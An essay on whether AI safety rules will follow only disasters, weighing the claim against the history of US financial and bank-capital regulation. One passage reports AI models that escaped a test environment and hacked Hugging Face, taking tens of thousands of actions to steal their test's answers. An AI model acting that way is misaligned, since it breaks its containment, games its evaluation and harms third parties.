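# Does financial regulation show that AI safety rules will only follow disasters?

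## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Financial regulation is the body of rules that governments apply to banks, stock exchanges and companies that sell shares or bonds to the public. Several of the best-known US statutes arrived soon after a collapse. Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 after the stock-market crash of 1929, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals brought down Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 after the global banking crisis that peaked in 2008. The law professor John Coffee drew a general rule from this sequence. In *The political economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) wrote that legislators can overcome the financial industry's resistance and pass comprehensive reform "only after a catastrophic market collapse", and that this has held at least since the South Sea Bubble, the British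 share mania that burst in 1720.

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence expect the same sequence there. They worry mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have the money and computing power to build them. Because newer models keep displacing older ones, a law on frontier AI usually needs a threshold, a level of size, revenue or computing power at which the rule begins to apply. Safety rules for these models are meant to prevent severe harms. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* describes an autonomous cyberattack that cuts people off from power or clean water, and a model that helps a terrorist build a biological weapon. Another such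 harm is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that its developers did not intend and cannot easily stop. Some researchers think that could end in human extinction. The argument from finance is not mainly about other AI laws, such as those on copyright, privacy or biased hiring software.

Some people in AI, reportedly including one company's chief executive, expect safety rules to come only after a catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the executive had privately described a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that some security experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 reactor accident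 in Pennsylvania. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025), who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, complains of having lost count of the allies who say the field can only hope for smaller disasters before a very large one. Elmore calls this the AI version of the saying that regulation is written in blood.

Financial regulation serves as the proof in the argument that AI safety rules will come only after a catastrophe. The argument is that governments regulated finance only after crashes and that the politics of AI works the same way, because in both cases a rich industry resists regulation, the public does not follow a technical subject, and politicians earn little credit for preventing something that has not happened.

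Some writers compare the two industries without claiming that AI safety rules will only follow disasters. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, likened today's AI industry to the largely unregulated finance of the 1930s to recommend the self-regulatory organisation, in which member firms write and enforce rules under a government agency's supervision. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows the safety buffers and stress tests that bank regulators built after 2008. A government can copy a tool from finance without waiting for a crash, so these proposals could be sound even if that claim were wrong.

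The forecast also has direct opponents. The 2026 essay *Warning shots* rejects the comparison with earlier technologies, arguing that a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians. The essay predicts that once politicians understand this, they will treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. Its best example is nuclear weapons, because governments understood how destructive they could be before any had been detonated. The example only partly supports the argument. Governments were convinced enough of the weapon's potential to build it, but the great powers did not propose nuclear disarmament until after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and those proposals failed.

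### Three claims that need separate tests

The argument bundles together three claims, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported the others.

"Only after" is the strongest version of the claim. It holds that no serious rule arrives until a disaster of the kind it addresses has happened. One binding rule with penalties would refute it, if a government clearly adopted that rule because of a prediction or a near miss. "Serious" has to be defined before the test, since a defender of the claim could otherwise dismiss every exception as too weak. Securities markets have been crashing for three centuries, so any modern financial statute comes after some crash. The claim is therefore meaningful only if "after" means within a few years of a crash and the law addresses the kind of loss that crash caused.

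The claim is also that a disaster is necessary for AI safety rules, but one might not be enough to produce them. A 2026 Financial Times column, *It’s clear we won’t regulate AI for safety’s sake*, is more pessimistic on this point than most people who use the finance argument. It gives the example of smoking, which has legally killed hundreds of millions of people since scientists showed in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer.

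The claim that rules are "likelier and heavier after" a disaster is about rates, so exceptions alone don't refute it. The legal scholar Stuart Banner made a similar claim in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997). He wrote that most major new securities rules in England and America had come right after crashes, but that this was "just a general trend, not an absolute rule", and that some crashes had brought no new rules and some new rules had come without a crash. It would be evidence against the claim if calm years produced major rules about as often as the years after a crisis, or if the rules from both periods were equally strict. To check this, a researcher has to count the crises that produced no new rules and the laws that followed no crisis, both of which are missing from a list that pairs famous statutes with crashes.

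The claim that "firms adapt around each rule" concerns what happens once a rule is in force, whatever brought it about. This behaviour is usually called regulatory arbitrage, which means lawfully rearranging a business so that a rule costs less while the risk stays much the same. A firm can shift activity across the perimeter, the boundary between the firms and activities a rule covers and those it does not, or it can stay inside and change whatever quantity the rule measures. It would count against the claim if, after a rule took effect, the firms it covered became safer and the risk did not reappear in another form or at firms outside the perimeter. Political decay differs from arbitrage because officials and legislators weaken the rule, often under pressure from the industry. In a summary of the same work on Dodd-Frank, Coffee describes reform laws that lose force this way, through equivocal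 implementation, tepid enforcement and eventual repeal of their provisions.

If "only after" holds, campaigning for AI safety rules before a disaster is wasted effort, and it makes more sense to have a bill drafted and ready. If only "likelier and heavier after" holds, early rules are difficult but possible. If firms reliably adapt, even a law passed after a catastrophe may not achieve its purpose. All this assumes that people survive the first catastrophe and can still legislate, which those most worried about AI doubt.

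American aviation law shows the difference between "laws follow crises" and "laws follow only crises". On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, according to the *Brief History* of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In May 1958 a senator introduced a bill to create an independent aviation agency, and the Federal Aviation Act became law that August. The FAA says a series of midair collisions and the coming introduction of jet airliners spurred its passage. From this episode alone, one might conclude that Congress regulates flying only after many people have died.

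But the federal government had been licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents for three decades by then, under the Air Commerce Act of 1926. President Calvin Coolidge signed that law at the urging of aviation industry leaders, who believed, in the FAA's account, that the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. Aircraft had crashed before 1926, but the account attributes the law to the industry's commercial hopes and not to any disaster. So although the 1958 Act followed a crisis, the 1926 Act is a counterexample to the claim that aviation laws follow only crises. The argument that AI safety rules will only follow disasters likewise claims more than what the law professor Roberta Romano calls the "iron law of financial regulation". *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2024) contends that Congress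 invariably adds regulation after a financial crisis, which could be true even if Congress also regulated finance in quiet years.

### Disasters, near misses and forecasts

Three kinds of thing can prompt a rule. A disaster is an event that has caused large, widely recognised harm, such as a banking crisis. A near miss is an event that revealed a danger but did little harm. A forecast is a reasoned prediction of harm. A crisis-driven rule is one that lawmakers make during a disaster or soon after it. An anticipatory rule is one they make because of a forecast or a near miss, before the harm has occurred on a large scale.

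The phrase "warning shot", common in AI circles, combines two of these. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes warning shots as events that could persuade people who are waiting for more evidence, often by causing harm short of extinction. That definition covers both a harmless laboratory scare and an accident that kills thousands. The essayist Gwern, in a comment that a reader quoted beneath Elmore's essay, uses the phrase only for events in which nothing bad happened, since people would just call anything worse a disaster. The difference is decisive for testing "only after", because a law that follows a harmless scare is evidence against the claim, while one that follows thousands of deaths supports it.

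Even with clearer terms, some events are hard to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its most advanced models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions while trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Kahn and Forlini note that safety researchers had predicted such incidents for years and that many people had dismissed the predictions. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing firm Apollo Research, stressed that the hack "caused real-world harm". Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK government's AI Security Institute, called it a clear warning shot.

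Suppose a legislature now passes a law on how AI companies must contain the models they test. A supporter of "only after" could point to the harm and count the law as crisis-driven. An opponent could reply that an intrusion at one company is nothing like a banking crisis, and count the law as anticipatory. A third person might credit the forecasts, since without them few legislators would have known what the hack meant. Under the definitions above, the incident was a near miss because the harm was real but not large. Reasonable people could set the threshold for a disaster lower, but the classification must not depend on whether a law passes. If it did, any rule could be said to follow a disaster, and no evidence could refute "only after".

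"Widely recognised" can be as hard to define as "large". Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, and by the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has moved on. The harm is enormous, but it would influence legislators as an AI disaster only if people connected the deaths to AI while they still cared.

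### Bank capital and risk weights

Much of the evidence from finance concerns a single kind of rule, the capital requirement. A bank pays for its loans with two sorts of money. Most of it the bank owes to somebody: depositors, bondholders, other banks. The rest is capital, which shareholders have put in or which the bank has earned and kept, and which it does not have to pay back. (Capital is often pictured as cash in a vault. It is a way of funding the loans, and the bank has lent it out along with everything else.)

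Suppose a bank has 100 of loans, funded by 92 of deposits and other debts and 8 of shareholders' capital. If borrowers default and the bank loses 5, it still has 95 of loans to cover its debts of 92. The shareholders bear the loss, and the depositors are safe. If the bank had started with only 4 of capital and 96 of debts, the same loss would leave it with 95 to cover 96, and it could not repay everyone.

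The damage seldom stops with that bank. Depositors who suspect trouble rush to withdraw, because those who come first get their money in full. To pay them, the bank sells assets quickly at low prices, which reduces the value of similar assets at other banks. Banks that lent to it lose money, sound businesses lose their source of credit, and taxpayers bear part of the cost if the government insures deposits or rescues the bank. Shareholders can lose no more than their stake but keep all the profit in good years, so they have reason to run the bank with less capital than would suit everyone else. A capital requirement sets the minimum amount of shareholders' money a bank must fund itself with, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors.

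Some loans are riskier than others, and regulators adjust for this with risk weights. A risk weight is a percentage by which the bank multiplies an asset before it calculates the requirement. The 1988 Basel Accord, an agreement among banking supervisors from a dozen or so rich countries, set the requirement at 8% of the weighted total. It gave ordinary loans to companies a weight of 100% and most home mortgages a weight of 50%:

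- 100 of corporate loans × 100% × 8% = 8 of capital
- 100 of mortgages × 50% × 8% = 4 of capital

A bank with 8 of capital could thus hold 100 of corporate loans or 200 of mortgages. If both kinds of loan earned a yearly profit of 1 per 100 lent, shareholders would make 12.5% a year on their money from the corporate loans and 25% from the mortgages. This example assumes that all the capital is shareholders' money, although the accord let banks meet part of the requirement with certain other items.

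If mortgages really are about half as risky, the weights are right and the difference in return is harmless. But each weight applies to a whole category, and loans within a category differ in risk. Under the 1988 rules, a loan to a solid manufacturer and a loan to a company close to bankruptcy both carried a weight of 100%, so each required 8 of capital per 100 lent, but the shakier company would pay more interest. A bank that replaced the first loan with the second would report the same capital ratio but be more likely to lose the money.

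## Case histories of crises and the capital rules that followed

Financial rules have followed disasters less regularly than people often claim. The laws and agreements usually cited as evidence start with the Panic of 1907 and end with the response to the 2008 crisis. The gap between crisis and rule ranges from six months to about ten years. One major agreement did not follow a crisis, and no finished capital rule has followed the most recent set of bank failures.

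| Event | Rule | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| Panic of 1907 (October) | Federal Reserve Act (December 1913) | 6.2 |
| Stock-market crash (October 1929) | Securities Act (May 1933) and Banking Act (June 1933) | 3.6 |
| Same | Securities Exchange Act (June 1934) | 4.6 |
| Same | Banking Act of 1935 (August) | 5.8 |
| Failure of Herstatt bank (June 1974) | Founding of the Basel Committee (December 1974) | 0.5 |
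| Mexico's debt crisis (August 1982) | International Lending Supervision Act (November 1983) | 1.3 |
| Same | Basel I (July 1988) | 5.9 |
| Savings and loan losses (from about 1981) | FDIC Improvement Act (December 1991) | about 10 |
| None | Basel II (June 2004) | – |
| Failure of Lehman Brothers (September 2008) | Dodd-Frank Act (July 2010) | 1.8 |
| Same | Basel III (December 2010) | 2.3 |
| Failure of Silicon Valley Bank (March 2023) | Capital proposal (July 2023), never adopted | – |

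Several of these intervals depend on which event they are measured from. The Banking Act of 1933 came more than three years after the 1929 crash, but only three months after President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country to stop a run.

### The Federal Reserve and the laws of the 1930s

In October 1907 a group of speculators tried and failed to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors ran on the banks and trust companies connected with them, including the Knickerbocker Trust, one of the largest in New York. Trust companies did much the same business as banks but kept less cash, and they did not belong to the clearing house through which the city's banks helped one another in emergencies. The United States had no central bank, so a private banker, J. P. Morgan, organised the rescue.

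In 1908, Congress passed a stopgap law on emergency currency and set up a commission to study reform. The Federal Reserve Act of December 1913 then created regional Reserve Banks that could lend cash to member banks against their short-term business loans. It required banks with a national charter to join and to keep reserves there. (Reserves are cash and deposits that a bank holds ready for withdrawals, and are different from capital.) State-chartered banks could stay out, and most did. When runs spread in the early 1930s, thousands of them could not borrow directly from the Reserve Banks, which Congress had created to lend in such crises. About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933.

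The act probably depended on both the panic and the election of 1912. The banker Paul Warburg had published an argument for a central reserve system in January 1907, nine months before the panic, but it won little support until the panic gave him an audience. The commission's plan, which would have left bankers largely in charge, failed in Congress, and the version that passed needed the Democrats to win the presidency and both houses in 1912. Congress might not have passed a law in 1913 without the panic, but had the Democrats lost, it would probably have passed a different one, or none for some years.

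The laws that followed the 1929 crash covered both the securities markets and the banks. The Securities Act of 1933 made companies register the shares and bonds they sold to the public and disclose their finances. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission, required regular reports from listed companies, and let the Federal Reserve limit how much investors could borrow to buy shares. The 1933 Banking Act separated deposit-taking from the underwriting of securities, capped the interest banks could pay on deposits, and set up the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which at first insured each depositor for up to $2,500. The Banking Act of 1935 made the insurance permanent and moved control of monetary policy from the regional Reserve Banks to Washington.

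None of these laws required a bank's capital to grow with its loans. Examiners continued to judge each bank's capital case by case for almost fifty years. The interest caps were still in force in the 1970s, when market rates rose far above them and savers moved their money into money-market funds, which the caps did not cover.

Much of what these laws contained was older than the crash. Kansas had begun vetting sales of securities in 1911, and almost every state had a similar law by 1933. By the FDIC's count, members of Congress had introduced 150 bills for deposit insurance or guarantees since 1886. Senator Carter Glass had been pushing a bill to curb banks' securities business since 1930, before the worst of the bank failures. Roosevelt and the large banks opposed deposit insurance even in 1933, and it passed largely because Representative Henry Steagall insisted on it. The crisis removed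 the majority against these ideas, which is some support for the claim that rules are more likely to pass after a disaster. It is weaker evidence about whether any of these laws would eventually have passed in calmer times, as the state securities laws did.

### Herstatt, Mexico and the first Basel Accord

On June 26, 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. They closed it at the end of the German working day, when it was still morning in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt their German marks and never received the dollars they were owed in return.

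By the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its first agreement, in 1975, divided responsibility for a bank's foreign offices between the supervisors of its home country and those of the host. This is the fastest response in the table and also the lightest. The committee has never had legal power. Its members agree on standards, and each country has to write them into its own rules. It set no capital requirement until 1988. It also did not close the time gap between the two halves of a currency trade, which had cost Herstatt's trading partners their dollars. CLS, a specialised bank that settles both halves at once, opened only in 2002.

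The next shock, a much larger one, came in August 1982, when Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt. Other countries soon followed. The largest American banks had lent more than their entire capital to Latin American borrowers. Regulators let the banks keep valuing many of these loans at close to face value, because writing them down would have meant admitting that some famous banks might be insolvent.

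The Reagan administration then asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the same countries. Many members saw the request as a bank rescue, and they made the International Lending Supervision Act of November 1983 a condition of the funding. The act directed federal regulators to set minimum capital levels for banks and gave them clear authority to enforce those levels. It required special reserves against the worst foreign loans. It also told the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman to press other countries to strengthen their own banks' capital.

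American regulators published numerical capital guidelines in December 1981, eight months before Mexico's announcement, because banks' capital had been shrinking relative to their assets for years. The guidelines left out the seventeen largest banks, which had the biggest foreign loans, until 1983, after the crisis had begun. The 1983 act responded both to the crisis and to a court decision early that year that threw out an order telling a small Texas bank to raise more capital. One can fairly object that the 1981 guidelines were not serious, given which banks they exempted. But the sequence fits the weaker claim better than the claim that rules come only after disasters. Regulators first issued a light rule full of exemptions in anticipation of trouble, and the crisis then led them to strengthen it.

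The first Basel Accord, now known as Basel I, is even further removed from the crisis that supposedly caused it. Higher capital requirements at home put American banks at a disadvantage against foreign rivals that could operate with less capital, and Japanese banks worried them most. By the late 1980s most of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese, and they held little capital by American standards. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard, raising the prospect that they would impose it on foreign banks in New York and London. The other members of the Basel Committee, including Japan, negotiated a common version by July 1988.

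The accord's text gives both motives. It lists the soundness of the international banking system first, and then a consistent framework "with a view to diminishing an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks". *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), by the political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, argues that the second motive mattered more. American officials wanted to satisfy voters who were angry about the debt crisis without leaving American banks to bear the cost alone, so they spread it to Japanese banks. On that account, Mexico's crisis still mattered indirectly, because it led to stricter American rules, which gave American banks a reason to want banks elsewhere bound too.

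The accord gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach the 8% minimum. At least half of that had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. Japan won a concession on the other half, allowing banks to count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital. Japanese banks held large blocks of shares in their customers. After the Tokyo market began to fall in 1990, that part of their capital shrank just as their borrowers got into trouble.

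Basel I dealt almost entirely with the risk that borrowers would default. It gave the bonds of rich governments a risk weight of zero, so a bank could hold any amount of them without holding capital against them. These governments seldom default, but the price of a long-term bond falls when interest rates rise, and the accord required no capital against that loss. An amendment in 1996 added a capital requirement for price changes in securities that banks held for trading and let banks calculate it with their own models. The requirement did not cover bonds that banks held for other purposes.

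### Savings and loans, and an accord without a crisis

The danger of rising interest rates was well known in 1988 because it had already ruined the American savings and loan industry. Savings and loan associations used short-term deposits to fund thirty-year fixed-rate mortgages. When the Federal Reserve drove up interest rates from 1979 to fight inflation, the associations had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By 1981 most of them were losing money, and the industry as a whole was insolvent when valued at market prices.

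The federal government first responded by loosening the rules. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 allowed the associations to pay higher interest and make riskier loans, in the hope that they would grow out of their losses. Their regulator cut the minimum net worth, a rough equivalent of the capital requirement, from 5% to 3%. An association with almost no net worth left had little to lose by gambling with insured deposits, and many did, mostly on commercial property. More than 1,000 failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion.

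Congress tightened the rules only in the second half of the crisis. A 1989 law abolished the industry's regulator and its bankrupt insurance fund, and required the associations to meet capital standards at least as strict as those for national banks. By then commercial banks were also failing in large numbers, and the FDIC's fund for them was running out of money. The FDIC Improvement Act of December 1991 gave the fund a larger line of credit from the Treasury. In return, it required yearly examinations, raised insurance premiums for riskier banks, and set steps that regulators must take as a bank's capital falls. These provisions applied to insured banks but not to investment banks such as Lehman Brothers, which funded themselves with overnight loans instead of deposits.

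This episode complicates the idea that a financial crisis always brings more regulation. If the crisis began in 1981, Congress responded by deregulating, and the idea holds only if the crisis began with the wave of failures in the late 1980s. Both dates are defensible, but a historian who already knows what Congress did in 1989 and 1991 will find the later one more natural.

Basel II, published in June 2004, cannot be traced to a particular crisis. The committee had opened the consultation in June 1999, criticising the first accord's risk categories as too broad. The new accord tied risk weights to credit ratings or, for large banks with their supervisors' approval, to the banks' internal models. It also added a capital requirement for losses from fraud, system failures and similar causes, and two further "pillars", one on supervisors' review of each bank and one on public disclosure. Asia's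 financial crisis of 1997 was still recent when the work began, but it explains little of what the accord contains.

Basel II, though, is weaker evidence against the claim that rules only follow disasters than it first looks. Supervisors did write hundreds of pages of new rules in fairly calm years. But the Basel Committee meant to keep total capital in the system about the same, and in a trial run by American regulators, the median bank's minimum capital requirement fell by about a quarter. The accord shows that regulators will rewrite a rule without a disaster, but it is poor evidence that they will raise capital requirements without one.

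Basel II did little about liquidity (a bank's ability to meet withdrawals in cash) or about the off-balance-sheet vehicles that banks had set up to hold mortgage securities. American commercial banks had not yet switched to Basel II when the crisis came, so they were still under a version of Basel I when they took their losses in 2008.

### The response to 2008

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months later. The act subjected bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets to stricter standards and yearly stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much capital each would lose in a severe recession. It also created a council of regulators to watch for risks to the whole financial system, and a procedure for winding down large failing financial companies outside the bankruptcy courts.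 It barred banks from most trading on their own account, required many derivatives to go through clearing houses, and established the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It left out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies the government had taken over a week before Lehman failed.

Some of these reforms had also been proposed earlier. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed an agency for the safety of consumer loans in the summer of 2007. In March 2008, the Treasury had published a plan to redraw the regulators' responsibilities. But the stress tests and the wind-down procedure came fairly directly from what officials had improvised or lacked during the crisis.

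Basel III, which the committee published in December 2010, required banks to hold more and better capital. The old 8% requirement allowed so many substitutes for common equity, the purest form of shareholders' money, that a bank could comply with common equity of only about 2% of its weighted assets. Basel III raised this to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%. A bank that dips into the buffer may keep operating, but it must limit dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt the buffer. The working minimum of common equity for 100 of ordinary corporate loans therefore rose from about 2 to 7. The largest banks face a further surcharge. Basel III also added two requirements that don't use risk weights in the usual way. The leverage ratio compares capital with total assets and similar commitments, and the liquidity rule requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold bonds to survive thirty days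 of heavy withdrawals.

The Basel Committee completed the last part of the Basel III accord in December 2017, nine years after Lehman Brothers failed. This part limits how far banks can use their own models to lower their capital requirements. American bankers and regulators call it the "Basel III endgame", and the United States had not put it into force as of early December 2026.

### The loosening, from 2018 to 2026

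*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), a study of ten famous booms and busts since 1720, found that governments had usually relaxed rules and supervision while credit was booming and tightened them after the crash. The new rules did not always last through the next boom. Britain's Bubble Act of 1720, which restricted the founding of companies with tradable shares, lasted a century, until Parliament repealed it under heavy lobbying at the height of the 1825 bubble. Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fitted the pattern least. Writing in January 2018, Dagher thought it highly likely that the United States was about to enter a period of deregulation.

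Four months later Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, with votes from both parties. It raised the threshold for Dodd-Frank's stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, and let the Federal Reserve decide which of them to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve reduced liquidity requirements for many of these banks. It also allowed all but the largest banks to ignore unrealised losses on their bonds when they reported their capital.

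Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Its customers were mostly technology companies, whose deposits far exceeded the insurance limit, and it had put much of their money into long-term government-backed bonds. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022, the bonds lost value. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold some at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after. Signature Bank failed that weekend and First Republic in May. The government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including those above the limit.

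The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, and published that April, put the main blame on the bank's managers. It added that the changes after 2018 had impeded supervision by "reducing standards, increasing complexity, and promoting a less assertive supervisory approach". A later independent review by the consultancy Starling found that the division of authority between the Federal Reserve's board and its regional banks had weakened supervision, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报, *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”* (2026). The rules from before 2018 may not have saved the bank either. Even the strictest version let banks leave out losses on bonds they said they would hold to maturity, and most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses were on such bonds.

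In July 2023, four months after the failures, regulators proposed a large increase in capital requirements. Most of the proposal came from the 2017 endgame agreement, which American officials had been preparing to implement for years, but the failures plausibly broadened its scope. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), the 2023 plan would have applied every part of the reform to all banks with at least $100 billion in assets.

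The plan would have raised common-equity requirements by 16% across the affected companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and by 19% for the very largest, according to Banking Dive. The banks fought it hard. Critics said it would make loans more expensive and weaken American banks against foreign ones, as Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* recounts, while supporters called it crucial for financial stability. In 2024 Barr outlined a version that would have raised the largest banks' requirements by 9%. Three of the largest bank failures in American history had led to emergency guarantees, but regulators finalised neither version of the plan, and Congress passed no major banking law in response during 2023 or 2024.

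After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, regulators began to loosen capital rules, and in November they eased the leverage ratio for the largest banks. Barr, by then an ordinary member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected in a dissent that the change depleted the banks' "loss-absorbing cushions of capital, without a clear offsetting benefit" (Federal Reserve, 2025).

On March 19, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, replaced the 2023 plan with three proposals, described in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). The first would apply the endgame to the largest banks, which would calculate their requirement once instead of twice. The second would lower requirements for ordinary lending at other banks. The third would change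 how the Federal Reserve measures the danger a giant bank poses to the financial system, which determines the size of its surcharge. The agencies expected overall capital to fall modestly but stay far above its level before 2008.

Aschettino and Pippett of the law firm Fox Rothschild, in *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*, report estimated cuts in required common equity of 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for large regional banks and 7.8% for smaller ones. A giant bank that needed 10 of common equity per 100 of weighted assets would therefore need about 9.5. They put the total cut at $87.7 billion, whereas a Federal Reserve official quoted in National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* estimated $20 billion to $21 billion, excluding the changes to stress tests and the leverage ratio. The two figures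 may not count the same things. Either way, a planned increase of 19% for the largest banks had become a planned cut.

One part of the package would tighten the rules, against the general loosening. Large regional banks would have to start counting unrealised losses on certain bonds in their capital, phased in over five years from 2027. This would end a 2019 exemption that had made Silicon Valley Bank look better capitalised than it was, and it is the clearest effect of the 2023 bank failures on the capital rules.

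Powell (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell*, credited the rules made after 2008 with substantially increasing the banks' resilience, but argued that almost two decades of experience had shown where to revise them. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, supported many individual provisions of the three proposals to loosen the rules, but none of the proposals as they stood. He cast the only vote against them on the seven-member board and warned of a "race to the bottom" among countries. A group of academics argued in Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks. Dagher's cycle predicts a loosening about this long after a crash, but we cannot tell from the timing alone whether regulators have learned which rules were wasteful or forgotten what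 the rules were for.

Some of the loosening is already final. On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to average each bank's stress-test results over two years and to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The three capital proposals were still pending in the first week of December. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that the board would finish them shortly, and the board scheduled a vote for December 10, according to an investors' newsletter (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). The rating agency Fitch expected no sharp fall in capital in the short term but warned that the changes together could wear down banks' buffers over several years, according to another Chinese newspaper, 中国基金报 (2026, *监管松绑，华尔街迎来重大利好*).

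Romano's iron law holds in part that crisis laws are hard to undo, and the record since 2010 is mixed. Congress has raised Dodd-Frank's main threshold fivefold, and regulators have reduced several requirements. But the act is still in force, and even officials who criticize it propose cutting capital requirements by only about 5%, which would leave them far above their 2007 level.

### What the choice of cases hides

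Nearly all of these histories start from a crisis, as do Dagher's ten episodes, which come largely from a well-known list of the greatest financial bubbles. Such histories can show how a particular law came about, including who had drafted it and what delayed it, but not how often laws pass in years without a crisis.

A historian who studies only crises can't tell whether they make new laws more likely. Suppose a century had ten crises, and Congress passed a major banking law within five years after eight of them. If the crises were spread out, those five-year windows would cover half the century. If Congress also passed eight major banking laws in the other fifty years, then crises made no difference to the rate, even though laws followed 80% of them.

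A history organised around crashes leaves out financial laws that did not follow one. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 made companies that controlled two or more banks register with the Federal Reserve and sell most of their other businesses. Congress passed it without a preceding banking crisis, because it was worried about the growing power of a few such companies, above all Transamerica in California. In 1999 Congress loosened regulation by repealing much of the separation between commercial and investment banking, prompted in part by a merger that the old law would have forced the companies to undo.

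Choosing cases because they involve a crisis also makes it easy to see causes that are not there. Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, while South Sea Company shares were still close to their peak, and the crash came that autumn. One of the Act's main backers was the company itself, which wanted to stop rival ventures from competing for investors' money. Yet the Act, the oldest example in the literature, is usually described as Parliament's response to the crash.

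## Counts of crises and financial laws over long periods

Several scholars have tried to list crises and laws separately and compare the lists, covering share markets, banks and company fraud. Most find that laws come faster after crises, but they disagree about how much faster, how to measure a law's importance, and which claim the numbers are supposed to test.

### Share prices and securities law

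Banner compared the dates of share price falls in eighteenth-century England with the dates when Parliament considered new securities regulation. Prices fell in 1720, 1733–34, 1746–48, 1753–56, 1758–62 and the early 1770s. Parliament considered new rules within a few years of the first fall. It did so again during the falls that began in 1733 and 1746, in the last year of the 1753–56 fall, and twice in the early 1770s. Every attempt came during or soon after a fall, although prices were falling in only about a third of the years between 1720 and 1773. But not every fall was followed by an attempt, since Banner lists none after the longest one, in 1758–62.

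The evidence for later periods is thin. Banner's article is a short conference comment, and its American examples are New York's law of 1792, which followed a crash the same year, and the federal acts of the early 1930s. It gives no list of crashes and laws for the 140 years in between, and the state securities laws that spread from Kansas after 1911 are hard to tie to any one crash. Banner also wrote that all eighteenth-century English regulation followed a sustained fall in prices. This is true except for the Bubble Act, which Parliament passed near the top of the market.

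The article also examined new information technology as a possible cause of regulation. Speculators had always been quick to adopt it. In the winter of 1791–92, three express stagecoaches a day ran between New York and Philadelphia, and traders sent agents back and forth to profit from price differences between the cities. They were also among the first users of the telegraph and the telephone. Banner found no burst of securities regulation that could plausibly be traced to any of these inventions, and predicted in 1997 that a crash would do more than computers to bring new rules. These technologies made trading faster, but nobody thought a telegraph might be dangerous in itself, so the finding is a weak guide to how governments treat a technology that people fear.

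### Banking laws from 1927 to 2010

Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, counted American banking crises and banking laws. Romano took the dates of the crises, 1929–33, 1984–91 and 2007–10, from economists' published chronologies, and the laws from a list of the most important statutes affecting banks compiled by the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer. Romano then removed laws that applied to business in general, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, leaving 25 laws dating from 1927 to 2010.

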